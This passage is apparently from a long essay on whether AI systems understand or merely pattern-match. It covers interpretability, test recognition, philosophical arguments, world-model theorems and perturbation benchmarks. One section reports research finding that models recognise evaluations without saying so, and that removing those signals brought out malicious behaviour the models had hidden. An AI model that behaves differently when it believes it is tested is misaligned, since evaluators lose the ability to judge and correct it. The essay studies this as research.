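These experiments are much better at showing that a mechanism exists than that it doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as successes that still capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute model they traced doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and it doesn't explain why the original attends to some earlier words more than others. The Jacobian lens is restricted mainly to concepts that fit a single vocabulary item, such as "spider" but not "a printer that still stores an administrator's old password".

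Researchers looking inside a model can also find things that aren't there. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had deliberately used a standard analysis that didn't correct for the many comparisons involved. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including some causal ones, can yield plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against a stated alternative.

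The better experiments above partly do this. For example, Gurnee and colleagues split their representations of concepts into the part the lens detects, which was only 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. When they asked the model to think of an item and name it, swapping the part the lens detects brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. A meaningless artefact would be unlikely to produce that difference.

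Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both scaled back their goals for interpretability research. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help to solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, but now prioritises work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were making progress and already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its products. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

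Saying that a model is "just pattern matching" is a claim about everything the model does. A researcher needs only one good experiment to show that Mole has a concept of a filter, but would need a nearly complete account of the model to show that it has learned only shortcuts, and both teams have stopped treating such an account as their main aim.

Lindsey also says the work has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team now helps investigate real incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems, where it matters what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

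### Models that recognise a test

Some of the clearest evidence from inside models concerns whether a model detects that it is being tested. This complicates the use of careful behavioural tests as an alternative when a model's internals are hard to read.

The usual method is a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the model's activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) averaged a model's activations over examples set in a test and over examples set in ordinary use, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. It did this for six datasets and all 80 layers of the model, which gave 480 probes, and compared the best with random directions and with crude cues such as prompt length. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes reliably distinguish the two settings.

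Models seldom mention that they are being evaluated, even when probes of their activations can distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six models, using real conversations with users as examples of ordinary use and well-known benchmarks as examples of tests. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model scored the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when a second model checked the outputs for statements about being evaluated, it found none in at least 93.9% of them. When the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations, the models talked about evaluation more, with scores rising by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

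A school maths problem doesn't look much like a chat with a customer, so a probe might separate them by style without detecting any awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) partly supports this concern. When the researchers asked models whether a text came from a test, much of the models' success depended on the text's format, and even a neutral rewording disrupted the performance of 13 of the 36 models. One model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. However, a probe trained on the original wording still separated the reworded texts almost perfectly. The model's answers had relied on surface features, while its activations held a more robust distinction that the answers didn't use. The contrast between pattern matching and something deeper can therefore exist within one model, even on the single question of whether a text comes from a test.

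The distinction can affect a model's behaviour. In the same experiments, strengthening or weakening the signal across several layers changed the success rate of harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points, while random changes had no effect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to put activations into words and another to rebuild the activations from those words. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated and didn't say so. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens during some safety tests, and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise hidden.

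Recognition of this kind weakens conclusions about what a system will choose to do more than conclusions about what it can do. Mole might stop collecting printer passwords once they are useless for its task because it has recognised the network as artificial, and still carry on collecting them at the bank. The tester would then be wrong to infer that it wanted them only for the task. Conclusions about ability are more reliable because recognising a test doesn't by itself supply the skill to pass it, but they can still be wrong. An agent that recognises a hacking puzzle can infer that somebody planted a flaw for it to find, and will keep looking, whereas a real network offers no such information. The tester might then mistake the agent's use of a puzzle writer's habit for insight into the network.

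A tester with access to the activations can suppress the signs of recognition and run the test again. The second result is only as reliable as the tool used to find those signs, and suppressing them may disturb something else in the model. A bank that rents Mole through a vendor's website can't run this second test because it sees the commands and reports but not the activations.

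## Can behaviour alone show that a system has a model of its world?

A bank that rents Mole could watch it work on hundreds of networks without ever seeing its activations. A well-known argument in philosophy implies that this wouldn't show whether Mole uses a model of the network or memorised moves, even if the bank could see what Mole would do in every possible situation. By contrast, a theorem from 2025 implies that an agent that does well on enough different goals must contain a world model, and that an outsider can extract this model by offering the agent choices. A world model here means information that predicts what would follow from each action in each situation.

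### A machine that looks up every reply

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, objected that judges are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's two-hundred-line program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions, yet his own secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considered a stricter standard, which needs no judge and counts a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, including ones that nobody makes. He then described a machine that meets this standard but, he thought, has no intelligence at all.

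Block imagines a machine that converses only by searching a list. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so suppose a huge team lists every one in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits any wit in them to the programmers.

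Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised the same objection to Turing's test in 1956, but philosophers usually associate the machine with Block and call it "Blockhead".

Block's conclusion is narrower than Searle's, whose Chinese room was supposed to show that no program could understand anything. Block allows that some programs might think, and that Martians who behaved as we do would be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently. He claims only that producing sensible behaviour by looking it up doesn't count as intelligence. For comparison, he describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, and whose games look brilliant until one learns that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other.

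Programmers could build a version of Mole in the same way, with a table that lists every series of responses a network might give and the best next command for each. Strictly, this version would fail the adaptation criterion because its programmers had foreseen every case, but the bank could discover this only by looking inside the machine.

### How large the table would be

Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

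A smaller design uses a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's remarks then multiply the number of branches, but this doesn't help much.

| Remarks by the judge | Replies needed for the last remark | Could anyone store them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 | Yes, in a large data centre |
| 2 | 10^30 | No, it exceeds the capacity of all the world's computers |
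| 6 | 10^90 | No, it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe |
| 50 | 10^750 | No |

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If "intelligent" meant "able to respond sensibly", an unintelligent machine that responds sensibly would be a contradiction, but there is no contradiction in such a machine. This seems right about the definition, but the bank wants to know about a program that runs on real computers, and no such program contains the table.

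That gives the bank a better argument than behaviour alone would. A language model's weights might take up a few terabytes, far too little to store 10^30 replies. If the model still responds sensibly to remarks drawn at random from that range, it must have found regularities that let it generate most of its replies from something far shorter than a list of them.

Compression rules out exact lookup but doesn't establish understanding, because a collection of narrow rules is also much shorter than a list. Block himself suggests that people in a long test would get bored, ramble and misread questions, so a program that had to do only as well as they do might manage with a few small trees and some tricks like Weizenbaum's. The argument also depends on how the tester picks the questions. Suppose a program has stored good replies to the million most common remarks. A tester who draws at random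 from 10^15 remarks has one chance in a billion of hitting a stored one, while a tester who types what people usually type may hit one nearly every time.

Some defenders of the behavioural standard built the size limit into it. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. On this view, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by means that avoid such an explosion. Daniel Dennett made this point in 1978 in response to an early version of Block's paper. Block answers that anyone who adds this condition concedes his case, because how a system produces its replies is part of its inner process. He adds that people, too, may only postpone the explosion for as long as they need.

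This is a small concession, because anyone can find out how large a program is and how long it takes to run without knowing how it works.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the argument at an earlier step and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One might support him by pointing out that the machine can't bring up anything that happened after its programmers stopped writing its list of conversations. But Block had already replied that this is ignorance, not stupidity, since a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years can still think. Like the castaway, the machine could discuss the news once somebody described it, because its list includes conversations in which the judge does so.

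### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett had a more general reason for trusting behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and earlier papers, he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: calculating from its physics, assuming that it will work as its designer intended, and asking what it would be rational to do given what it ought to believe and want. He called the third method the intentional stance. People usually predict a chess program's next move this way, by assuming that it wants to win and looking for the best move, rather than by calculating from the voltages in its chips. He held that a system's having beliefs and desires consists in nothing more than its behaviour being reliably predictable by this method.

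The method is justified only if it predicts things that a simpler description would miss. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing to knowing that lecterns are heavy. The method would add a great deal with Mole, because someone who assumes that Mole wants to reach the payroll server and expects printers to hold old passwords can predict what it will do on a network with a printer, without one, or with one that is switched off.

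A tester could apply this view without examining a system's internals. The best way to predict the lookup machine is to ask what Aunt Bertha would say. If a system has beliefs whenever attributing them predicts its behaviour reliably, then the machine has Aunt Bertha's beliefs, which many people find hard to accept. Dennett could avoid this conclusion by adding the condition about search, but then behaviour alone would not be enough to show that a system has beliefs.

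In practice, a prediction can also be reliable in every situation anyone has tried and then fail in the next one. Dennett himself used a wasp as his example of this for thirty years.

### The wasp that repeated itself

The female digger wasp stings a cricket to paralyse it, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside as if to check the burrow, and then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. According to the story, she will do this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. Her behaviour is a fixed routine, though it looks like forethought. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name *Sphex*, for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

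Moving a Sphex wasp's cricket while she inspects her burrow, to see whether she repeats the inspection, is a perturbation test. The tester changes either a problem's appearance or its solution, but not both, and checks whether behaviour changes only when the solution does. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the wasp anecdote to its source and found that the results had been mixed from the start.

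| Who did the test | What the wasps did |
|---|---|
| Jean-Henri Fabre, 1879, first colony | One wasp repeated the check forty times, and the others he tried were just as persistent |
| Fabre, second colony of the same species | The first wasp pulled the cricket straight in after two or three moves, and its neighbours did so sooner or later |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, about 1900 | An American wasp dropped the check after a handful of moves, on each of three days |
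| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | Wasps of a related kind repeated it up to twenty times and then stopped |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | Another related species repeated it three or four times at most |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated it all fifteen times, 10 broke the pattern, 5 gave up looking for the prey, and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Dennett and Hofstadter took the story from Dean Wooldridge, an aerospace engineer who told it in a 1963 book about the brain. Wooldridge seems to have found it in a popular biology book of 1931, where the same paragraph also reports the Peckhams' contrary result. He left out that result and Fabre's name, so his readers could not easily check the story. Fabre had himself observed a cleverer colony, but had already dismissed it as a minority.

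The most obvious lesson is that a small sample can mislead. If Brockmann had tested one wasp instead of 31, she could have concluded either that wasps follow a fixed routine or that they learn. Fabre got opposite results from two colonies of the same species. The wasps that gave up the routine after twenty moves would have seemed unable to change their behaviour to anyone who stopped at ten.

The repeated check may also have been the right thing to do. Teschner pointed out that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and grab the prey, so the visit is part of bringing it in. He also mentioned parasites, which could make another inspection worthwhile. Brockmann thought that the routine kept prey from getting stuck in the tunnel. If the check was useful, moving the cricket did not change the wasp's best response, and her persistence was not evidence of whether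 she could adapt. Kenton and colleagues' mouse posed the same problem, since only a change that altered its best choice could distinguish an agent from a clockwork copy. Similarly, if one device in forty still accepts a factory password, it is sensible for Mole to try the password on forty devices in a row, though a tester watching might call it sphexish.

Breaking the pattern isn't proof of understanding either. A wasp that varied her routine at random would also pull the cricket straight in sooner or later. One of Teschner's wasps, working on a steep slope, gives better evidence. Her caterpillar slid away six times while she turned round. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs as she turned. The new method addressed the sliding, which a random variation would seldom do.

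Even if a wasp really failed this test, that would tell us little about its other abilities. Each wasp that Baerends studied looks after several nests at once. It inspects a nest without bringing prey, and the number of caterpillars it delivers later that day, or even the next, depends on what it found there. Keijzer observes that ethologists came to treat the cricket test as a minor detail, while cognitive scientists went on using it to describe insects in general.

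### Reading a model from an agent's choices

A finite set of tests can mislead, but a tester might do better by knowing which tests to run and what the results would imply. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem, still widely cited, that was meant to show that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves only that a certain kind of controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet this condition, though nobody would call it a model of the system.

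Theories of rational choice have a related weakness. Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that if someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, we can describe that person as pursuing some goal based on some beliefs. But the beliefs only have to fit the choices and may be false. We could even assign beliefs and goals to a program that acts at random. Dennett's stance has the same problem unless the observer checks the attributed beliefs against the world. Richens and colleagues make this check, because their theorem concerns how closely the information in an agent's policy matches what happens.

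Richens and colleagues use "world model" in a fairly strict sense, to mean an estimate of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with a limit on the estimate's error. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term applied to learned simulators, video generators and much else.

The theorem measures an agent's competence with two numbers.

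- *Goal depth*, n, is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence. "Reach the printer, then read its settings, then log in to the server" has depth 3. Goals can also offer alternatives, so that achieving either of two sequences is enough.
- *Failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal up to depth n at least 90% as often as the best agent could. On a goal that the best agent achieves 80% of the time, it must succeed at least 72% of the time.

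To see how choices can reveal a probability, suppose Mole is on a cyber range where a command unlocks a printer with probability 0.3, and the printer locks itself again after each attempt. The tester tells Mole to contact either machine A or machine B, then send the command ten times. If Mole contacts A, it succeeds if the printer unlocks at most k times, and if it contacts B, it succeeds if the printer unlocks more than k times. Mole can't influence the printer, so all it can do is pick the likelier option.

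| k | Chance of at most k unlocks | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

A competent Mole switches from B to A when k reaches 3, and 3 out of 10 is the printer's true probability. If Mole acted on a probability of 0.6, it would not switch until k reached 6. At k = 3 it would then choose B and succeed 35% of the time instead of a possible 65%, far below the 90% the theorem assumes. So an agent can't do well on all these goals unless its policy contains roughly the right number, and the tester can read that number from its first moves. The tester recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

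A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate has a margin of error. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate differs from the true P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With δ at 0.1, the limits are as follows.

| True probability | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
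| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

An agent that often fails at very long tasks can be as likely to have a good world model as one that rarely fails at shorter tasks. For example, an agent that achieves goals only a tenth as often as the best agent, but does so up to a depth of about 890, must contain a model as accurate as that of an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 100.

### Rare events

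The last row of the table is less encouraging for security. If the true probability is 0.01 and the depth is 100, the estimate may be off by 0.015, more than the probability itself. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned that the event can happen.

Suppose a command crashes an old hospital server one time in a hundred. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for sending the command and one for the result, and the first move uses another, so a goal of depth 100 has room for 49 attempts. The chance of no crash in 49 attempts is about 61%, so a Mole that knows the true risk will bet on "no crashes", and so will a Mole whose policy treats a crash as impossible. With δ at 0.1, the second Mole's bet fails the competence requirement only at 75 attempts, which takes a goal of depth 151. Rarer events need proportionately deeper goals, yet a rare crash or a rarely triggered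 alarm may be what the hospital most needs Mole to know about.

A different goal might reveal sooner whether a Mole treats the rare event as impossible. If that event were the only way to succeed, a Mole that treated it as impossible might never try, whereas one that knew it could happen would. A tester who cares about a particular rare event should therefore make the best choice depend on it, rather than assume that a generally competent system models it correctly.

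### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each length. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. This matters because no real agent is likely to meet the theorem's requirement on every goal.

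But these agents already had explicit world models. Each estimated the probabilities from its wandering and used them to plan, and the researchers did not give the procedure those estimates. The experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model known to be there. It is not evidence that a system trained another way, such as a language model, acquires one.

The procedure would also be slow in any realistic environment. Even the toy world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and each needs its own series of questions. A network of 30 machines, each either compromised or not, has more than a billion states. A tester could ask about only the few most important transitions, and would have to rely on Mole understanding some very strange instructions.

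### A table can contain a model too

Richens and colleagues prove their result for any sufficiently competent agent, however its designers built or trained it. The result must therefore apply to a lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and every history of events. Such a table would pass the same tests, and the tester could extract the same probabilities from it.

The theorem therefore doesn't refute Block. A list of the shortest route between every pair of addresses in a city contains the city's street map, in the sense that someone could reconstruct the map from the list. But a clerk could read out routes from the list without having any idea of the map. The paper claims only that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

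If a street closed, someone with a map could find a way round, while the clerk would go on reading out the old route. The city could print a new list for every combination of closures, but even a hundred streets that might close would require about 10^30 lists. So the theorem and the argument from size work best together. Competence across many goals shows that the program has the information, and competence across a huge variety of changed circumstances, in a program of limited size, shows that it doesn't store the information as a plain list. Neither shows that Mole has one general principle instead of a large set of narrow rules.

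### Agents that look only one step ahead

If every goal can be achieved or missed in a single step, the theorem gives no useful limit on the error, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could do better. An agent with such goals needs to know only which action is best, not how likely it is to work. Suppose Mole has one guess at a password and picks "admin" over "1234". Its choice is right as long as "admin" is at least as likely to work as "1234", whether "admin" works half the time or one time in a thousand. A tester who sees only such choices therefore can't rule out any probability for either password.

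Unlike immediate goals, longer goals make the agent weigh probabilities, as when it must compare ten attempts on one machine with a single attempt on another. A benchmark of isolated questions, each scored on one immediate answer, can't provide this kind of evidence, however many questions it has. Breaking into a network takes many dependent steps, so it is at least the kind of task that could.

### What the agent can see

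The original theorem assumes a finite world with fixed probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. An intruder sees very little of a network, and language models usually choose their words partly at random.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of these assumptions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that knew nothing could toss a coin between two options, exactly one of which will succeed, and would always do at least half as well as the best agent. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, are enough, and that the error then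 falls faster as the goals get deeper.

The extension to agents with a limited view applies even to an agent that sees the same thing in every state. Such an agent can wander at random until it reaches the printer and sends the command, and since the goals have no time limit, wandering is as good as any other method. It needs knowledge only for its first move, when it bets on how often the printer will unlock. Cifuentes acknowledges that the agent could achieve a goal without realising it, and that penalising the agent for taking longer might make the result false. If the goals described what the agent sees instead of the true state of the world, the agent could perform perfectly without any knowledge of the world behind its observations.

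On a cyber range, the tester knows the true state of every machine and can set goals in those terms. But real penetration tests have deadlines, and an intruder that wandered at random would soon set off an alarm. The extended theorem therefore fits Mole's situation better than the original did, but not completely.

### A world that changes

Both versions of the theorem assume that the probabilities stay the same. The agent faces new goals in a world it already knows, whereas the adaptation criterion concerns changing circumstances. In an earlier paper, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent able to cope with a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two results that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

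Suppose that whenever Mole scans a certain server, an alarm goes off and the server disconnects it at the same moment. To plan well on this network, Mole only has to predict that both events follow a scan. It doesn't need a model of which one triggers the other, and no either-or goal on this network would reveal which it assumes. But if an administrator switches the alarm off, Mole could wrongly predict the result of its next scan even with a perfect model of the old network, because the scan will be safe if the alarm triggered the disconnection and will still get Mole disconnected if the disconnection triggered the alarm.

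## How do language models do on altered and unfamiliar problems?

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested language models by changing one thing in a problem and leaving the rest alone, much as switching off an alarm changes one thing in Mole's world. They mostly use school exercises and puzzles, which are easy to alter and mark. People who say that the models only match patterns often rely on these tests, although the best-known results concern models that companies have since replaced.

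### What a change in score can show

Suppose a school exercise reads, "Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3. How many are left?" The answer is 21. A tester can rename Ana and change the numbers, which leaves the method the same. The tester can also replace "breaks 3" with "is given 3", a small change to the text that makes the answer 27. A program that has stored the answer 21 will fail on both versions. A novelty test goes further and uses a problem that does not closely resemble any the system has seen.

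If a model does worse on altered problems, its original score depended partly on something in the original wording. The altered score is a better guide to the model's ability than the size of the drop. Suppose a model has memorised a fraction m of the original problems and can work out a fraction g of any others. It will score m + (1 − m)g on the originals and g on the altered versions. If those scores are 95% and 80%, the model had memorised 75% of the original problems but could also solve 80% of new ones. This comparison assumes that the altered problems are no harder than the originals, but often they are, for mundane reasons such as larger numbers.

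A score that stays steady on altered problems can also mislead. If g, the share of unmemorised problems a model solves, were 99%, a model that had memorised three-quarters of the originals would fall only from 99.75% to 99%, a drop too small to notice. The developer may also have trained the model on altered versions, or the model may have enough narrow rules to cover every change the tester thought of.

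People's scores fall as well. In 1979 researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six worked out an age from the two numbers. The children presumably knew that the number of animals had nothing to do with the captain's age, but they had learned that a maths question has an answer and that you get it by using the numbers. Without results like this, a tester could easily mistake a habit that people share for a defect specific to machines.

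### Changed sums and strange rules

The best-known test with school arithmetic is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from researchers at Apple. They turned 100 word problems from a popular benchmark into templates, filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, and tested more than twenty models on the resulting problems. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The score of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, hardly dropped.

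Language models did much worse when researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. On these problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points, o1-preview's by 17.5, and the worst model's by about 65.

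Subtracting the small kiwis is stronger evidence of pattern matching than the effect of changing names, since a model that represented what was being counted should not subtract them. The model probably relied on a pattern in school exercises, where nearly every number matters. The pupils in Grenoble made a similar mistake, but they were seven to nine years old, and one would expect an adult to do better.

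*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested language models on familiar tasks with changed rules. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. The researchers built eleven pairs of tasks, each with a familiar and an altered version, including programming in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. They also asked simple control questions to check that a model had grasped the new rule. GPT-4 and the other models usually did much worse under the unfamiliar rules, though often better than chance. Giving them worked examples reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

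"Reasoning or Reciting?" concludes that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the altered ones too, so some of their skill carried over. There were exceptions, such as a spatial task on which GPT-4 scored highest under the usual rules but its score fell the most when they changed, while the weaker PaLM-2's fell the least. A buyer who compared only the ordinary scores could therefore have picked the less robust system. The paper also expects that people in a hurry would make more mistakes in base 9, but that people with plenty of time could avoid the extra mistakes.

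### Long puzzles and hollow definitions

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a team at Apple tested several of them on puzzles that could be made harder in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models did well with few disks, but beyond about eight their accuracy collapsed, and on the hardest puzzles they wrote less working instead of more. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

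A small, constant error rate would also produce a collapse, so the collapse doesn't prove that the models never knew the rule. For example, a solver could know the rule perfectly but make three mistakes per thousand moves.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 91% |
| 7 | 127 | 68% |
| 8 | 255 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Less than 0.001% |

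Few people could write down 1,023 moves without a mistake either, however well they understood the puzzle. The Apple researchers replied to a version of this objection that blamed the random element in how models choose words. DeepSeek-R1 had originally scored 18.2% at eight disks and failed at nine. When the researchers removed the random element, it failed at eight. Randomness therefore doesn't explain the failures, but a model can still make mistakes without it.

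Their better reply is that models also fail at short puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Models failed with only three pairs, which takes eleven moves. A solver with the slip rate above would make all eleven moves correctly 97% of the time, so these failures need another explanation.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, and that *The Illusion of Thinking* had marked models as wrong for not finding one. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used only solvable versions, models got more than a hundred pairs across. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with a boat that holds four, one pair can ferry the others over in turn. The same study found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi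 at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to solve it in stages.

The *Comment* also attributed the failures to limits on how much text a model could produce. At ten tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out 13 disks but leaves ample room for eight. The same models solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy when asked for a short program that prints the moves. This shows that the length of the answer alone had made the task impossible, but it's weak evidence of understanding, because that program appears in many textbooks. A fairer test would change a rule, for example by forbidding certain moves between pegs, and ask for a program that solves the new puzzle.

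*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model may pass an exam on a concept without understanding it. A teacher can check a pupil's understanding with a few well-chosen questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it may still answer all those questions correctly. The authors call this apparent understanding a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

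In one study, seven models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology about 94% of the time, but then often failed to recognise examples, produce their own or edit examples to fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

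People also explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, more often than the argument from exams implies. Physics students who can recite Newton's third law regularly say that a lorry pushes harder on a car than the car pushes back. Still, few people would explain rhyme, fail to rhyme in the next line and immediately notice the mistake. The result fits what Lindsey and colleagues found inside Claude, which added two numbers by one method and described another. A correct explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model will act on it, whether the explanation is about a poem or in an agent's report on a network.

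All these scores describe models from 2023 to 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. A perfect score on the same questions today wouldn't mean much either, because the question about Oliver's kiwis has been on the internet since 2024 and any new model may have trained on it. To learn about the models of 2026, testers need problems that those models haven't seen.

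### Chollet's measure

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that makes unfamiliar problems central. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task shows little by itself, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some terms, his formula averages the following over a range of tasks:

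(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience).

*Priors* are what the designers built in, and *experience* is what the system has encountered that is relevant to the task. *Difficulty of generalising* is high when the system's past experience contains little of the solution. Suppose two versions of Mole become equally skilled at breaking into an unfamiliar kind of network, one after ten practice networks and the other after ten thousand. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

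Chollet's measure is the closest anyone has come to measuring "intelligent adaptation", the property that Mayoral-Vilches used as the criterion for autonomy. It treats adaptation as a matter of degree and does not refer to understanding. Nobody can compute it exactly, because Chollet defines its terms by the length of the shortest program that would do a given job, and no general method can find that length. He therefore designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, as a practical substitute.

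Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw on basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so general knowledge gives little advantage. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on the first version, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that one can solve such puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, a method that would seldom work outside a puzzle.

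The second version was meant to resist this. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best models scored about 3% in May 2025, and it doesn't treat scores below 5% as meaningful. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top score in the annual competition, which uses hidden puzzles and allows no internet access, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

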